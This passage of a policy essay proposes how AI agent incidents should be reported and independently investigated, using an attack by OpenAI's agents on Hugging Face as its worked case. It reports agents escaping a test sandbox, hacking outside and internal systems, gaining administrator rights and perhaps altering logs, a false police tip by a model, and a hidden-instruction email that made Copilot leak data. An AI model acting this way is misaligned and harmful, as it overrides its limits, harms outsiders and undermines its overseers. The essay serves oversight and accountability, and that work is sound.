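A simple example shows how much a harm threshold can miss. Suppose AI companies have 1,000 failures a year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of turning severe, whatever its cause. One flaw, perhaps a faulty check on which websites an agent may visit, causes 20 of the failures. If investigators review only severe failures, they will have about 10 cases a year. The chance that at least one of them comes from this flaw is

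1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

Now suppose they also review a random 5 per cent of the other failures. The chance that any particular failure gets a review rises to

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0595

and the chance of reviewing the flaw at least once becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0595)²⁰ ≈ 71%

Sampling 5 per cent of the other 990 failures adds about 50 reviews to the original 10. That is six times as many reviews for about four times the chance of examining the flaw. The sampled cases would have to get shorter reviews to keep the workload manageable, and a short review might not find the cause.

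The example assumes that severity is pure luck, an assumption that favours sampling. If this flaw's failures turned severe 1 time in 10, the severity trigger alone would have an 88 per cent chance of catching it. Sampling helps most with flaws that rarely do harm now but could do more when companies give agents wider access.

The sample need not grow with the number of failures. If companies had 20,000 failures and the flaw still caused 2 per cent of them, a random sample of 60 would have about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one failure the flaw caused. But investigators can sample only the failures they know about.

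The essay *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that the public knows about severe failures inside OpenAI only because its agents hacked an outside company. An AI model later hacked OpenAI's own systems, on 19 July, which the essay considers far more serious. OpenAI might have disclosed these failures anyway, as Anthropic did with some of its own, but a severity trigger based on harm to outsiders would not have required it to.

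### Who decides

If the company decides whether a failure is severe enough to trigger a review, it can choose a low estimate of the damage. Even hospitals, which have no clear incentive to overlook injured patients, miss about half of all harm events. If the review body decides instead, it needs facts that only the company has.

Arnold and Llerena find a similar problem in the state laws. The laws make reporting depend on whether an agent deceived its developer and whether it increased the risk of catastrophe, but officials often cannot tell until someone has investigated.

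Separating the decision to report from the decision to investigate would help. The company would report what the agent did, and the review body would decide within, say, ten days whether to investigate. Victims could also report directly, but the review body would need to know whose agent had harmed them, which supports GovAI's recommendation about tracing agents.

If a review body has full discretion over which cases it takes, a government might press it to leave a favoured company alone. Automatic triggers for the worst cases would reduce that risk, as would a duty to publish reasons for turning a case down, but a determined government could still deprive the body of funding.

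### How near misses enter

Other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. A duty to report near misses will achieve little unless companies also have to look for them. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do a poor risk assessment if reporting depends on its results and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

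Companies could find near misses by searching their test runs at scale, as Anthropic has done for a more serious kind of failure. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found six in which its models had reached the real systems of three organisations. The instructions had described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

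A random 5 per cent sample would have meant reading about 7,050 runs, with only a 26 per cent chance of including any of the six. It would be better to have software search every run for forbidden actions and people review a sample of what it finds.

As with hospitals, the company that searches hardest for failures may look the most dangerous. Publishing the number of runs searched would help, since six breaches in 141,006 runs look less alarming than six breaches alone. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. That would make reporting less frightening, but outsiders could no longer tell which companies were improving.

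### What companies must preserve

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, identify three kinds of record that investigators need. The first is a log of all inputs to and outputs from the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning. The second is documentation of the system, with a history of changes, and the third is details of the tools the agent used.

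A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, let an attacker send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. Public notices described the attack but did not explain why it worked. The assistant may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. These faults could need different repairs, and Ezell and colleagues argue that investigators would need the assistant's logs and reasoning to tell them apart.

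Complete logs contain private information, so Ezell and colleagues would put only redacted extracts in the initial report and keep the rest for investigators. They suggest storing logs for a limited time, and longer for risky uses such as financial decisions. When they wrote, Anthropic normally kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days, and some approved customers could arrange for no storage.

A 30-day storage limit would have been too short for the false police tip, which Anthropic took more than two months to notice. That failure happened in an internal test, where customers' privacy is not an obstacle, so the law could require longer storage for tests with little objection except to the cost.

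Sidhu and colleagues add records of the organisation's decisions, such as who approved a change and how staff raised concerns. Lawyers who discourage written reports after cyberattacks would probably discourage these records too. A law could list the decisions that need a written record, including any decision to restart a system after a breach.

### Powers to compel

A review body with legal powers could set its own questions, unlike an invited investigator. On 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published an outline of what outside investigators should ask and what access they might need. A public body could adopt a standard list like this in advance, leaving companies less to negotiate.

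Technical monitoring cannot replace these powers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI systems in use. Commercial technology already supports 15 of them, but Ansari found that their readiness depends on cooperation from the company running the system. A company under investigation may not cooperate.

Even with full access, investigators would struggle to explain what a model did, because, as Ortega notes, researchers cannot yet reliably explain a particular output by examining a model's internal workings. Investigators therefore also need help from the people who trained the model, and a subpoena cannot compel willing help. The NTSB invites companies to supply experts and keeps its legal powers in reserve. This seems better than relying on subpoenas, provided that the company's experts do not write the conclusions.

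### Protecting people who speak

GovAI recommends only a pilot of safe harbours. That caution is sensible, because even Denmark's successful scheme for air traffic controllers combined protection for people who reported with a penalty for failing to report.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For a voluntary system, it suggests that developers pay a kind of bond in advance and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. A bond could also make penalties more credible for a start-up that might otherwise be unable to pay a large fine.

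Victims have the best reason to object to broad protection. Hugging Face should not lose a claim for damages because OpenAI told the government what happened. There is also reason for caution in the history of American environmental audit laws, as toxic pollution rose where companies received sweeping immunity. Protecting only what companies tell the government would leave logs and other facts available to plaintiffs, but for that reason it might not reassure company lawyers.

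### What to publish, and when

Arnold and Llerena would let a company send a brief notice while it deals with an emergency and a fuller report afterwards. A review body could also publish in stages, with a factual account after about a month and its conclusions later. Publishing facts early can improve the investigation. Arnold and Llerena point out that once the basic facts about Hugging Face were public, outside experts and employees of rival companies raised many useful questions.

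To avoid helping attackers, the review body could send details of a software flaw to the software's maker first and publish them after the flaw is fixed. It should hear a company's objections to publishing trade secrets but make the final decision itself.

A redaction does less damage if readers can see where it is. When OpenAI limited verbatim excerpts of its agents' reasoning, Wijk and colleagues paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. An AI review could easily copy that convention. It cannot prevent people from recovering withheld material in unexpected ways, as they did when they reconstructed cockpit audio from images the NTSB had published.

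### Who checks the repairs

The NTSB can publicise a refusal to follow its recommendations but cannot overrule it. Shepardson reports that, after the Washington collision, the NTSB's chair said equipment the FAA had not agreed to require could have warned the airliner's pilot 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

Ortega's agency could order the change. That would be faster when the investigators were right, but a mistaken order would spread the same error to every developer. A compromise is to require developers to reply publicly to each recommendation and let a separate regulator decide which recommendations become compulsory.

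Someone must also test whether the repair works. Waymo said it had updated all its affected cars, yet they continued to pass stopped school buses. An AI developer could also mistakenly believe its repair had worked, so outsiders should repeat the failed task with variations the developer has not seen.

### Where aviation is a poor guide

Copies of an AI model share the same learned parameters, whereas two aircraft of the same type differ in wear, crews and maintenance. A flaw in one copy is therefore usually in all of them, although different tools or instructions may keep it from showing. One good investigation can lead to a fix for many systems at once, and delaying it leaves all of them exposed to the flaw.

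Investigators can also rerun some AI failures, which they can't do with an airliner crash. They can restore the same model, settings and tools, then change one instruction and see whether the behaviour disappears. But a rerun may not reproduce the failure, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt, websites change, and a model may behave differently in a test. Investigators with legal powers might have insisted on running the main model behind the Hugging Face attack in a sealed environment, though this is risky with a model that has already escaped from one test.

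AI logs may be less trustworthy than flight recorder data. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on a cluster running the software that hosted their message board. OpenAI collected its copy of the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages but could not rule it out. Most transcripts were also missing small parts of the agents' activity. Developers should store logs where agents cannot reach them.

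A victim's records provide another check. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face's own analysis traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI's agents had no obvious way to edit those records once Hugging Face secured them.

The AI that investigators use to read the records can introduce errors. One of the AI agents helping Wijk and colleagues reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A commenter on the online version of their report objected that using a model involved in the attack to investigate it would fail catastrophically if the models really were conspiring. Having people check a random sample of the results would reduce the danger.

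Finally, if a report takes as long as the NTSB's usually do, the developer may have replaced the model before the report appears, and findings about that model's behavior may be of little use. Findings about permissions, monitoring and decisions to restart should stay useful longer, because a company often keeps the same procedures when it changes the model.

### The scheme applied to Hugging Face

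These choices suggest a two-level system. Within 72 hours of discovering that an agent had breached a limit on the minimum list, a developer would send a short notice to the review body, which would briefly examine a random 5 per cent of these cases. The body would have to open a full public review if an agent seriously injured someone or broke into an outsider's system, and it could open one if several notices suggested a pattern.

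The table applies this to the attack on Hugging Face. The dates and time limits for later steps are illustrative.

| When | What the scheme would require | Evidence or judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| Late May to early July 2026: staff discover unauthorised internet access and, later, that agents control an internal system | OpenAI sends notices, and the body considers a review | Mostly judgement: accidents often have precursors, but nobody has tested this trigger on AI |
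| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack | Hugging Face reports it, and the body opens a full review | Evidence that victims can expose a failure first; judgement that any break-in should qualify |
| About 20 July: OpenAI identifies its agents | OpenAI notifies the body and secures the logs and the model | Evidence that incomplete records limited the real investigation; judgement about the deadline |
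| Late July and August: investigators visit OpenAI | The body sets the questions, protects interviews and reruns the model if it can do so safely | Evidence that fuller data changed the findings; judgement that protection would make staff more candid |
| Late August | The body publishes the facts established so far | Evidence: the invited investigators published within four weeks |
| Early 2027 | The body publishes causes and recommendations, and OpenAI has 90 days to answer | Evidence that public replies expose refusals; judgement about the timing |
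| Late 2027 | Outsiders test the repairs on OpenAI's current models | Evidence that companies can wrongly believe a repair works; judgement about when to test |

The scheme would probably not have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had discovered the compromise of its internal system on 5 July, its notice would have been due on 8 July. Agents started the main message board that evening and began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, too soon for any investigation to finish. Even if OpenAI had filed three earlier notices, reviewers sampling 5 per cent of notices would have had only a 14 per cent chance of examining at least one of them. A rule that developers must explain their repairs before restarting a test might have helped more, but it would also have delayed many harmless tests.

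On 5 August, OpenAI first publicly described how agents had used a message board in the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Staff had seen the board in late May. A notice about it would have reached the government about two months earlier, although it might have attracted little attention among many others.

The clearest benefit of a public review would have been a wider investigation, covering the decision to resume testing and how agents came to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure after the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that outside advisers validated its key findings, but OpenAI engaged those advisers. A public body could have checked the same findings without depending on OpenAI for its appointment.

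Writing a list of limits that covers a known attack is easy. The police tip is a harder test, because Anthropic had not told its model not to submit forms. A minimum list could forbid agents to send false information to outsiders, but few people would have thought to include that rule before the incident. A fairer test would be to freeze the list now and count how many of next year's serious failures it doesn't cover.
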